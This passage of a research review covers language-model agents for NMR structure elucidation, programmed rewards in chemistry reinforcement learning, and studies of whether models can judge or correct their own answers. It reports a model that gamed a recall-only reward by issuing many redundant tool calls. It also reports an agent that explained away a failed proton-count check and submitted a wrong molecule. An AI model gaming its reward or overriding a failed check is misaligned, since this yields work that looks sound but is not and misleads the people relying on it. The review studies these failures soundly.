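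A program can confirm an answer if it has the true structure to compare it with, as in a benchmark, but a chemist with an unknown compound has only its spectra. Even a forward simulator can only show how well a proposed structure fits the spectra, not prove that it is correct, because the simulator's predictions contain errors.

### An agent with four checks

In *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem*, Espejo Morales, Hinz and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built that relies on such checks. They trace the approach to DENDRAL, one of the first expert systems, which proposed structures from mass spectra and used rules to discard implausible ones. Experts had to write all of DENDRAL's chemical knowledge by hand. In the new system, a general language model supplies much of this knowledge, helped by tables of chemical shifts and written instructions on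 how to approach a structure.

The agent receives the molecular formula and the raw files from an NMR instrument. A program turns the files into lists of peaks, which the language model can correct if it suspects noise or solvent. The model then records which groups of atoms might explain each signal, assembles candidate molecules, and tests them with four checks:

1. **Formula.** The candidate must have exactly the given formula.
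2. **Degree of unsaturation.** The number of rings and multiple bonds in the agent's notes must agree with the number that the formula implies.
3. **Proton count.** The areas of the proton signals must account for the hydrogens in the formula, to within one. The program also allows for one missing hydrogen per nitrogen, oxygen or sulfur atom, because hydrogens on those atoms may not appear.
4. **Chemical environments.** The number of different kinds of hydrogen and carbon in the spectra must agree with the number expected from the candidate's symmetry.

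The degree of unsaturation extends the hydrogen count from the methyl propanoate puzzle to other elements. A chain of *C* carbons with only single bonds holds 2*C* + 2 hydrogens. Each nitrogen makes room for one more, and each halogen atom takes the place of one. Every missing pair of hydrogens means one ring or double bond, and a triple bond accounts for two pairs. With *H* hydrogens, *N* nitrogens and *X* halogens,

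degree of unsaturation = (2C + 2 + N − H − X) / 2.

One of the agent's test molecules was mCPBA, an oxidant with the formula C7H5ClO3. Its degree of unsaturation is (14 + 2 + 0 − 5 − 1) / 2 = 5. The benzene ring contributes four (one ring and three double bonds), and the C=O group contributes one.

This calculation can't distinguish isomers, since they share a formula. The proton count can't either, because it compares the spectrum with the formula. Only the count of chemical environments depends on how the candidate's atoms are connected.

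The methyl propanoate puzzle makes a good test of how far that count can go. The spectra have three proton signals and four carbon signals, and six acids and esters have the formula C4H8O2:

| Candidate | Kinds of hydrogen | Kinds of carbon | Matches both spectra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methyl propanoate | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Ethyl acetate | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Propyl formate | 4 | 4 | No |
| Isopropyl formate | 3 | 3 | No |
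| Butanoic acid | 4 | 4 | No |
| 2-Methylpropanoic acid | 3 | 3 | No |

Counting removes four of the six candidates, but ethyl acetate and the right answer both pass every check. Only the signal positions can rule out ethyl acetate, and the agent depends on the language model and the tables of shifts to interpret them.

The agent made a mistake of this kind with fenbufen, an anti-inflammatory drug. Fenbufen's acid group is at the end of a short carbon chain, but the agent's first choice had it directly on a benzene ring. Both molecules have the formula C16H14O3, 12 kinds of carbon and 8 kinds of hydrogen, so none of the checks could distinguish them.

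The acid carbon's signal at 174 ppm could have shown that the acid was on a chain, where acids absorb at about 174 to 180 ppm, rather than on a benzene ring, where they absorb at about 167 to 172 ppm. The agent's notes gave a single range for both, and the agent ranked the right molecule second. A programmer could add a finer rule for this case, but chemistry has many such cases.

The agent's error on mCPBA began in the data, where only two carbon signals remained after processing, one of them spurious, and the C=O signal was missing. With two different language models, the agent proposed a chlorodihydroxybenzaldehyde, which has the same formula and degree of unsaturation as mCPBA. The isomer proposed with GPT-5.4 has five kinds of carbon, while mCPBA has seven, so a strict count against the two signals would have penalized the correct molecule more than the wrong one. Even an exact check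 can therefore rule molecules out safely only when the spectra are clean.

The wrong molecule failed the proton count, but GPT-5.4 blamed leftover solvent and water and submitted the molecule anyway. In Kambhampati and colleagues' loop, a failed hard check would have blocked the answer. With data this poor, a strict rule might well have left the agent with no answer, but that would still have been better than a confident wrong one.

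### Comparisons with students, specialised models and coding agents

Espejo Morales and colleagues tested the agent on measured spectra from three collections: simple molecules for teaching, 15 small molecules that graduate students had also attempted, and 34 drug-like molecules from AstraZeneca. They counted an answer as correct only if the agent's first choice matched the true molecule, including the three-dimensional arrangement of its atoms.

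| First choice correct | Teaching set | Student comparison | AstraZeneca |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent with Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 71.1% | 20.6% |
| Agent with GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 66.7% | 7.8% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5 122B | 55.0% | 35.6% | 2.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 62.3% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 55.6% | 24.4% | 6.9% |
| Alberts and colleagues' specialised model | 50.3% | 69.3% | 14.7% |
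| Graduate students | – | 66.7% | – |

The agent's best version roughly equalled the students, since its lead of four percentage points is less than one molecule out of 15. It also roughly equalled the specialised model on those molecules, without training on spectra and without the infrared data that model used.

On the teaching set, how the specialised model compares with the agent depends on the model's training data. The table gives its score before it had trained on any of that set. After training on part of the set and on 33,000 other measured spectra, it identified 96.2% of the test molecules, well above the agent's score. A laboratory with plenty of its own measured spectra might therefore do better to train a model than to use the agent.

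Codex and Claude Code, two general coding agents, received the same raw files and a similar task description. They could write their own programs but had none of the agent's chemical tools. Espejo Morales and colleagues conclude that the agent's advantage comes partly from its tools and instructions, not only from the language model.

That is plausible, but it doesn't show how much the four checks contribute. The coding agents also lacked the program that converts raw files into peaks and used different language models. No experiment removed only the checks.

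The choice of language model has a large effect on the results. With the same tools and checks, the agent identified 81% of the teaching molecules using Kimi K2.6 and 55% using Qwen3.5. On the AstraZeneca molecules, the agent with GPT-5.4 did worse than Codex did without the checks.

A better final judge would also have helped. With Kimi K2.6, the agent's first five choices included the right molecule for 90.0% of the teaching set, nine percentage points more than the share for which it ranked that molecule first. Still, there is little reason to leave the checks out, because they add very little running time. The language model accounted for 83% to 99% of the total.

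### Programs as graders during training

Chemists usually don't know the true structure when they need an answer, but it is known for training problems. A program can therefore grade a model's attempts at these problems exactly, and reinforcement learning can use the grades to make good answers more likely. Supporters of these programmed rewards point out that they take little compute, give the same answer the same grade every time, and involve no learned judge that the model could exploit.

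A common method, called GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. If attempt *i* receives reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If one of five attempts gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The successful attempt has an advantage of 2 and each of the others has −0.5, so training makes answers like the successful one more likely. If all five fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

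Narayanan, Bou and colleagues used this method to train ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model, on about 640,000 chemical problems (*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, 2025). It beat general models of the time and human experts at tasks such as proposing or modifying molecules. It reached 70% accuracy at predicting reaction products after 46,000 examples, while a conventional specialised model had reached 64% after training on nearly 480,000.

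The ether0 project also shows how hard it is to program every reward. Grading relied on trained models for more than a quarter of the problems, because no simple rule gives a molecule's solubility or the product of a proposed reaction. In the structure elucidation task, ether0 received a formula and some background on the organism that makes the molecule, but no spectra. That isn't enough to determine one structure, so the program accepted any molecule with a Tanimoto similarity of at least 0.7 to the true one.

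In some tasks, ether0 began to produce molecules with undesirable pieces that the exact rules didn't forbid. The researchers removed such answers from later training data and added a bonus for better molecules near the end of training.

A programmed reward also can't teach a model that never succeeds. *MiST* (Bran, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tried reinforcement learning on a general Qwen model that could barely write valid SMILES, and the model's accuracy at predicting reactions stayed at 0%. Further training on chemical text and worked questions brought the same model to 25.2%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 29.8%, so most of the improvement came from the earlier training.

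### One model in place of CheMatAgent's search

*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to trained scorers. For the tool-calling task that Wu and colleagues had built CheMatAgent to do, they replaced its separate models, trained scorers and tree search with one language model that calls a tool, reads the result, and continues until it can answer.

Training had two stages. First, the model learned to imitate reference solutions, which list the right calls and end in a complete written answer. It then went through reinforcement learning with a reward based on two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's calls that match the reference, including their inputs, and recall is the share of the reference calls that the model made. The F1 score combines them:

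F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The reward is 2 × F1 − 1, so it runs from −1 to 1. If a question needs three calls and the model makes those three plus an unneeded fourth, precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.86, so the reward is 0.71.

Dariani and colleagues used the same two base models and 200 test questions as CheMatAgent. Tool F1 measures whether the system chose the right tools, and return F1 measures whether the tools gave the right results. The pass rate is the share of final answers that a GPT model judged correct.

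| | Tool F1 | Return F1 | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, single model | 95.76 | 88.89 | 68.50% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, search with trained scorers | 90.80 | 81.10 | 67.32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single model | 95.93 | 89.70 | 64.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, search with trained scorers | 92.47 | 85.41 | 72.20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, search with GPT-4o grading answers | 90.79 | 86.36 | 72.30% |

The single model chose tools better with both base models and needed no search. With Qwen, its pass rate was also higher, but only by about two questions out of 200. With Llama, the search had a pass rate of 72.30% against 64.00% for the single model, a difference of about 17 questions. Final answers matter most to a user, so the Llama results don't fully support the paper's title.

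The pass rates aren't perfectly comparable either. Wu and colleagues report using GPT-4o to judge the answers, while Dariani and colleagues used GPT-4o mini with the same instructions. The earlier percentages also don't work out to whole numbers of questions out of 200, so the two groups may have counted differently.

Dariani and colleagues offer a reason for the weaker answers. Their reward depends only on the tool calls and ignores the final answer, whereas CheMatAgent's search scores the answer itself. A separate test of the training stages fits this explanation:

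| Pass rate | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 54.0% | 24.5% | 53.0% |
| Imitation only | 65.5% | 69.5% | 65.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 60.0% | 62.5% | 57.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 68.5% | 64.0% | 68.0% |

Imitation alone beat reinforcement learning alone with all three models. Imitation trains the model on every call and a well-written answer from the reference solutions, while the reward gives it only one number for a whole attempt. With Llama, adding reinforcement learning after imitation improved the choice of tools but lowered the pass rate from 69.5% to 64.0%. The best single Llama model was therefore trained without a programmed reward, and it came within three points of the tree search.

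The first row also complicates the comparison with CheMatAgent. Untrained Qwen passed 54.0% of the questions when it followed Dariani and colleagues' procedure, but only 22.5% in Wu and colleagues' test without search. Some of the single model's success therefore probably comes from presenting the tools and the task better.

### The reward that encouraged useless calls

Dariani and colleagues also tried a simpler reward based on recall alone. An extra tool call can never lower recall, and it may raise it by matching something in the reference solution. Qwen, trained on this reward without prior imitation training, learned to make 18.33 calls per question, while the reference solutions averaged 3.15. About half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used. Recall reached 98%, but precision fell to 20%, and in 97% of cases the model used all its allowed calls without giving an answer.

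The program had computed recall correctly every time, but recall was not what the researchers wanted to reward. Using F1 fixed the problem because it also depends on precision, which useless calls lower. If a model makes 18 calls when three would do, its recall can still be 1, but its F1 is then only 0.29 and its reward is −0.43. With the F1 reward, Qwen averaged 3.06 calls per question and always finished within its allowance.

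An exact rule can also be too strict. Dariani and colleagues tested another version, in which half the reward depended on whether the final answer contained the tools' results exactly. The model's answers gave 92% of the numbers to within 1%, but only 57% matched exactly, so the program often penalised good answers for rounding. This version was the least stable of those they tested.

All of these rewards need reference solutions. Wu and colleagues had already produced them for the training questions, using language models to draft the tool calls and then running or inspecting the results. Dariani and colleagues had to discard 57 of the 1,623 training questions because the references no longer matched what the tools returned, mostly because a tool looked up information that changes over time. The reward also marks a valid solution as wrong if it uses a different tool from the reference.

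Structure elucidation has more reference answers, since databases contain many molecules with known structures and spectra. During training, a program could reward a model for naming exactly the right molecule. But when the model proposes a structure for an unknown compound, the program has no reference answer to compare it with.

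## Whether language models can recognise a wrong answer

Ethyl acetate and methyl propanoate may both pass the exact checks, so choosing between them requires another method. If a language model could reliably recognise the wrong molecule, there would be little need for a separate scorer.

### How good a judge has to be

Suppose 10% of a model's proposed answers are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 90 right ones and 180 wrong ones, so a third of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 90% of the wrong ones too, it accepts 90 right answers and 810 wrong ones. Only 10% of the accepted answers are then right, the same share as before judging.

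If a judge accepts a fraction *t* of the right answers and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, then

odds after judging = odds before judging × (t / f),

where the odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. The first judge has a ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 1 to 2. The second has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing.

A judge can have high overall accuracy and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. If 10% of proposals are right, a judge that rejects all of them is correct 90% of the time.

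### Early experiments on self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers knew the right answer and stopped the process as soon as the model gave it. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

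| | First answer | Stopped when right | Model decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, maths word problems | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, maths word problems | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction using the first version, which can never change a right answer to a wrong one. Even those gains may owe little to the model's reviews. The common-sense questions have five options, so after one wrong answer, two different random guesses among the other four would include the right one half the time. Guessing alone would therefore raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

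When GPT-3.5 had to judge for itself whether its answers were wrong, its score on these questions fell sharply. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often looked relevant, and that asking the model to look for problems pushed it towards another option. The wording of the request affected the results, but none of the three versions they tried improved on GPT-4 Turbo's first answers. With the mildest version, GPT-4 Turbo's score on word problems fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of 200.

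Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, graph colouring and planning. In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The planning problems came from Blocksworld, in its ordinary form and with the names disguised. GPT-4 proposed an answer, judged it in a separate query, and tried again until it accepted an answer or had made 15 attempts. In another version, a sound program judged each answer and told GPT-4 only whether it was right.

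| | One attempt | GPT-4 judges | Program judges | Right answers GPT-4 accepts | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 79% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 4% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 85% | 19% |
| Blocksworld, disguised | 4% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 0.5% |

The last two columns come from a larger test that covered only judging. In graph colouring, GPT-4 was more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. Its verdicts were still correct 72% of the time, because it rejected nearly every answer and most were wrong, but rejecting every answer would have been correct 76% of the time.

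GPT-4 judged ordinary Blocksworld plans fairly well, and self-judgement helped there. It was also a decent judge in the Game of 24, where it was 7.6 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, but few of the proposed answers were right. If 5% were right, about 71% of the answers it accepted would still be wrong. It also sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and then rejected it.

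The content of the criticism often mattered less than the verdict. When GPT-4 simply answered the same question up to 15 times and the program picked out any right answer, it did about as well as in the table on every task except the Game of 24, where it did worse. Detailed criticism clearly helped only in Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised success to 87%.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding an error separately from fixing it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to simple tasks, mostly with wrong final answers. Human annotators marked the first mistake in most of them, and a program marked the rest. In one, PaLM 2 was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. Such mistakes are easy to see, and the annotators almost always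 agreed. GPT-4, the best of five models, found the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of the solutions.

The researchers then told PaLM 2 where its mistake was, had it write a different step there, and let it finish the solution. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step corrected 5% to 22%, so knowing the location helped considerably, but part of the gain came from trying again.

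Checking each step separately led to more false alarms. If a model wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, it will find fault with 46% of correct 12-step solutions. A small model trained to find mistakes on four of the tasks was tested on the fifth, with each task left out in turn. It did better than the much larger PaLM 2, which was given instructions and examples, on four of the five tasks. This supports the case for trained scorers, although the small model still wasn't accurate enough to make the correction procedure reliable.

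### What newer models have changed

Newer reasoning models find errors of this kind much more often. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the error-finding test:

| Correct verdicts | GPT-4 | Qwen3 30B, standard | Qwen3 30B, reasoning | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching brackets | 17.1% | 15.2% | 38.1% | 88.7% |
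| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 57.2% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| Arithmetic | 44.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 92.0% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 2.8% | 50.8% | 64.3% |

The two versions of Qwen3 differ mainly in whether they were trained to reason at length before answering, and this training made a large difference on three of the tasks. So Tyen and colleagues' finding that models can't find errors no longer holds for strong reasoning models on simple tasks. The test measures false alarms less well, because most of the solutions contain a mistake.

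The newest evidence has the same limitation. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra looked for errors in solutions already known to be wrong. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with 42 of the 48 error locations it checked, and judged the proposed repair correct in 33 of those 42 cases.

von Recum and colleagues also inserted mistakes into reasoning that had been going well. Nine open models usually noticed or ignored the mistake and still reached the right answer. But the researchers had chosen problems that every model could already solve. A model that knows how to solve a problem may recover from a planted error and still miss one that comes from its own lack of knowledge.

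In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five newer models revise their answers without outside help. One task was to choose true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Such values are hard to find but can be checked mechanically. Another task used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. "Right answers lost" is the share of initially right answers that the model changed to wrong ones.

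| | Formulas, before and after | Right answers lost | Expert questions, before and after | Right answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 27% |

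(Gemini Pro is version 3 for the formulas and 2.5 for the expert questions.)

Every score rose, which contradicts the general claim that models can't correct themselves. On the formulas, the models kept almost all their right answers and corrected many wrong ones, so they could evidently tell the two apart.

On the expert questions, by contrast, four of the five models abandoned more than half of their right answers, and their scores rose only because they had so many wrong answers to change. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12% of the answers it had first got wrong, close to its original success rate of 11%, so it seems more likely to have guessed again than to have judged its first answer.

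Clear rules can make self-judgement much more effective. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) returned to Blocksworld with models from 2024. They gave the model a list of what must be true before each action and what the action changes, and had it check a plan one action at a time, recording the new arrangement of blocks. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. When Gemini judged each plan five times and took a majority vote, it did nearly as well as when a sound program judged the plans. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve.

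How well self-refinement works still depends on the task. In *CORE* (2026), self-refinement beat majority voting by five to seven percentage points on block-stacking problems but trailed it by three on the Game of 24.

Small reasoning models also miss their own mistakes. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used another model and a program to track what Qwen3 8B had established at each point in a logic, number or planning puzzle. When Qwen3 drew a conclusion that its earlier results didn't support, its own checks seldom caught the error. Human reviewers confirmed only 9% of the steps that a process reward model trained on mathematics flagged as unsupported. A separate judge therefore doesn't help much if it was trained on the wrong kind of problem.

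Judging a molecule against its spectra resembles both of Stav and colleagues' tasks, since comparing signals is mechanical but predicting them takes expert knowledge.

### Finding mistakes in descriptions of molecules

In *MolErr2Fix*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether language models can find errors in chemistry. They had five models describe molecules written in SMILES, and chemists annotated 1,193 errors in the descriptions of 525 molecules. One description identifies a molecule as 2-butanol and gives its formula as C4H10O. The SMILES is `CCC(CC)O`, which has five carbons, so the molecule is pentan-3-ol, C5H12O.

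The benchmark has four tasks:

1. **Detection.** The model says which of six types of error a description contains, such as a wrong functional group or a miscounted chain.
2. **Localisation.** It marks the faulty text.
3. **Explanation.** Given the faulty text, it explains what is wrong.
4. **Revision.** Given the faulty text, it writes a correction.

The detection score is the F1 score, out of 100, for the error types the model reports. A location counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the chemists' marking. GPT-4o decided whether each explanation and correction meant the same as the chemists' version.

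| | Detection | Localisation | Explanation | Revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 51.0 | 35.4 | 13.7 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43.5 | 27.9 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek chat model | 43.8 | 50.2 | 15.2 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.6 | 31.6 | 20.9 | 7.9 |
| Grok-3 | 66.6 | 41.1 | 21.6 | 7.4 |
| o3-mini | 39.1 | 29.0 | 41.1 | 2.8 |
| o4-mini | 48.9 | 24.1 | 43.1 | 3.6 |
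| DeepSeek reasoning model | 53.5 | 31.2 | 18.4 | 2.0 |

(The paper seems to have swapped the detection scores of o4-mini and the DeepSeek reasoning model. The table gives the values that follow from their other results.)

Only Grok-3's detection score is clearly higher than what a program could get by reporting all six error types for every molecule. Such a program would miss no errors, and because the descriptions contain 2.27 errors per molecule on average, at most 38% of its reports would be correct. Its F1 could therefore be as high as 55.

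Every description in the benchmark contains at least one error, so the results don't show how often a model would reject a good description. Calculating what share of accepted answers are correct requires both that rate and the rate at which the model accepts bad ones.

In Tyen and colleagues' study, PaLM 2 could often repair a simple mistake when given its location, but here no model's revisions matched the chemists' corrections more than 12.5% of the time. Strict grading probably explains part of this difference, because a good explanation often contains the correction, yet o4-mini explained 43.1% of the errors correctly and was credited with correcting only 3.6%. Strict grading affects the explanation scores less, but even the best model explained fewer than half of the errors correctly.

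GPT-4o had particular trouble detecting errors in counts and positions. Its detection score was 12.7 for errors in the number of atoms or groups and 7.9 for errors in where a group is attached, though this may be partly because these errors are rarer. Wu and colleagues conclude that models notice flaws in wording more easily than numerical or spatial errors. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones might do considerably better.

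### Right answers from wrong chemistry

In *From Answers to States*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 5,620 problems from the ChemCoTBench-V2 benchmark. The problems involved reading and changing molecules and predicting reactions. The models had to write down specified intermediate results, which a program checked. Some checks, such as whether a ring count was correct, used only the rules of chemistry, while others compared the result with a reference solution.

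The models' answers were much more accurate than their reasoning. When asked whether two SMILES strings represent the same molecule, the models were right 86.9% of the time on average, but all their intermediate results matched the reference in only 29.9% of cases. Valid reasoning that differs from the reference doesn't explain the low match rate, because the models also passed the checks that need no reference only about 30% of the time.

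Qwen3.5 Plus predicted the correct product for one reaction but named a reaction type that disagreed with the reference. Someone who checked only the product would have missed the disagreement.

ChemCoTBench-V2 tests whether models can produce sound reasoning but doesn't test whether they can judge it. A model might write a wrong ring count and notice the error when it rereads the count. The results do show a problem for any judge that relies on a model's written reasoning. A correct molecule may come with wrong statements about its structure, so a judge that rejected every answer with a faulty step would reject many correct answers.

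### Three explanations

A gap in knowledge that leads a model to propose ethyl acetate may also lead it to approve that answer. This fits the contrast between formulas and expert questions in Stav and colleagues' results. It also fits the low explanation scores in MolErr2Fix, where the wrong text is already identified for the model.

Sometimes, however, the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it. GPT-4 rejected expressions it had correctly calculated to equal 24, and in the K-MSE study, the model that had proposed benzene recognised thiophene once it was given a short description. More reasoning or better instructions may fix such failures, but they can't supply a fact the model never learned.

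A language model might know plenty of chemistry and still misread the molecule it is judging, because SMILES notation makes the structure hard to read. Atoms that are neighbours in the molecule may be far apart in the text, and a ring appears only as a pair of matching digits.

*Beyond Chemical QA* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the benchmark, reports that adding systematic chemical names helped models understand complex structures because the names spell out the functional groups, but it gives no figures for the effect. In ChemCoTBench-V2, Guo and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3.2 some of the intermediate results it would otherwise have had to work out. Its accuracy rose from 86.3% to 100% at recognising equivalent SMILES and from 42% to 100% at identifying ring systems, though the hints for these two tasks may have come close to giving the answer away. Such hints made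 almost no difference to ring counting or to extracting a molecule's core framework.

SMILES notation can be only part of the explanation for the models' failures. The format isn't impossible for a language model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's frameworks had an average similarity of 0.96 to the right ones, though no other model exceeded 0.65. GPT-4 also failed on number puzzles and graph colouring, which didn't involve SMILES.

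**Models tend to overrate their own answers.** Zhuang and colleagues suggested this as the reason GPT-4o mini gave its own molecules high scores, which had a correlation of only 0.03 with true quality. The DeepSeekMath-V2 paper reports a similar tendency when a model wrote a proof and graded it in the same response.

But a model that gives its own answers high marks may be just as generous to everyone else's, so high marks don't necessarily show favouritism. Models aren't always generous, since GPT-4 rejected 96% of the right answers in graph colouring. Models still do badly on MolErr2Fix, where they mostly judge descriptions that other models wrote.

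Comparing a model's marks for its own wrong answers with its marks for another model's wouldn't settle the matter. Its own wrong answers tend to contain exactly the mistakes it can't see, so it might approve them more often without favouring them at all. Tyen and colleagues note that the difference between judging one's own work and another model's still needs study. Three changes to the judging task would separate the explanations better:

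| Change | Judgement should improve if |
| --- | --- |
| Add the relevant facts, such as a table of chemical shifts | the model lacks knowledge |
| Replace SMILES with a list of each atom's neighbours | the notation hides the structure |
| Tell the model that its own answer came from another model | the model favours its own answers |

Chemistry suits the last of these tests well because a program can write any molecule in a standard SMILES form that gives no clue to who proposed it, whereas a model might recognise its own essay by the style. The test would have to include right answers as well as wrong ones, because a change that makes a model reject more right and wrong answers alike wouldn't make it a better judge.

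Of the three explanations, missing or unused knowledge has the best support. Bohnet and colleagues come closest to the experiment in the first row, because their instructions included the rules for judging a plan. Difficulty with SMILES probably adds to the problem in chemistry, especially for weaker models. There is much less evidence for favouritism.

### Why strategies are easier to judge than atoms and peaks

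Bran and colleagues found that strong general models could judge whether a synthesis route followed a chemist's strategy, which seems to conflict with the results on molecules. The results differ partly because conventional software generated the routes, so the models didn't have to catch errors like the missing carbon atoms in ReTRACE, and partly because the two tasks require different things.

To decide whether a route forms a ring early, a model has to find the reaction that forms the ring and see where it comes in the sequence. It can misread the position of a methyl group elsewhere in the molecule and still judge the route correctly. The ester puzzle requires a more exact reading of the structure, because moving a single oxygen turns the right answer into a wrong one.

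The number of details a model must get right also matters. The carbon and proton spectra of methyl propanoate have seven signals in total. If a model interpreted each one correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all seven right only 48% of the time. If a question about strategy depended on two facts, the model would get it right at least 81% of the time under the same assumptions.

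The pattern is similar in ChemCoTBench-V2, where the models averaged 77% on questions about reaction types and mechanisms but only 36% when predicting the exact product. The tasks differ in format as well as in detail, so the comparison is rough. Broad chemical questions can also be hard. When the models ranked possible conditions for a reaction, they nearly always gave a valid ranking, but their intermediate results fully matched the reference only 11.6% of the time.

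## How much of the improvement comes from the scorer

GPT-4o mini identifies 3.7% of the MolPuzzle molecules in a single attempt and 27.3% with K-MSE. The trained scorer may not account for the whole gain, even though language models are poor judges of molecules, because K-MSE also gives the model descriptions of likely fragments, shows the critic a drawing and formula of each answer, and runs a search.

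### Taking K-MSE apart

Zhuang and colleagues tested several partial versions of the system on GPT-4o mini, and also gave the fragment descriptions to the competing methods:

| Version | Exact match | Molecules out of 216 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single attempt | 3.7% | 8 |
| Single attempt, with fragments | 11.1% | 24 |
| MCT Self-Refine, with fragments | 10.6% | 23 |
| Self-refinement, with fragments | 15.7% | 34 |
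| Majority voting, with fragments | 17.1% | 37 |
| K-MSE, language model as scorer | 13.4% | 29 |
| K-MSE, language model helps retrieve fragments | 15.3% | 33 |
| K-MSE, no drawing or formula for the critic | 20.8% | 45 |
| Full K-MSE | 27.3% | 59 |

(The paper gives the results for the two language-model substitutes only as differences from the full system, 13.9 and 12.0 percentage points. The table subtracts these from 27.3%.)

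The fragments alone tripled the accuracy of a single attempt, and they helped every other method too. Adding the search with the language model as scorer improved accuracy only a little more. It identified 29 molecules using the fragments, the drawings and the formulas, while plain voting with the fragments identified 37.

This fits the correlation of only 0.03 between the language model's scores and true quality. With a correlation that low, choosing the final answer by score is close to picking one at random from the tree. Voting at least takes into account how often answers recur.

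One way to divide the credit is to add the parts in order. The fragments raise GPT-4o mini from 3.7% to 11.1%, the search and the critic's extra inputs raise it to 13.4%, and the trained scorer raises it to 27.3%. On this count, the scorer's judgements account for 59% of the 23.6-point gain.

Replacing the scorer in the full system lowers performance by 13.9 points, replacing the retriever lowers it by 12.0, and removing the drawing and formula lowers it by 6.5. These losses add up to 32.4 points, more than the whole gain, because the parts depend on one another. A description of thiophene makes the right molecule more likely to appear in the tree, but that helps only if the scorer then picks it. There is therefore no single correct percentage for the scorer's share of the gain.

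Part of the gain comes from an ordinary program that computes the formula for the critic. Without it, the critic had to work out the atoms from the SMILES and the drawing. Exact matches fell to 21.8%, and the share of final answers with the required formula fell from 41.2% to 34.7%. Removing only the drawing lowered exact matches less, to 23.6%.

### The scorer's separate jobs

K-MSE uses the trained scorer to retrieve fragments, to choose which answer to revise, and to pick the final answer. The version with a language model as scorer replaced the trained scorer in the last two jobs at once and apparently kept it for retrieval. No experiment removed the trained scorer from all three jobs, so its full contribution could be larger than 13.9 points. The voting result with fragments may also depend on the trained scorer, if it retrieved those fragments.

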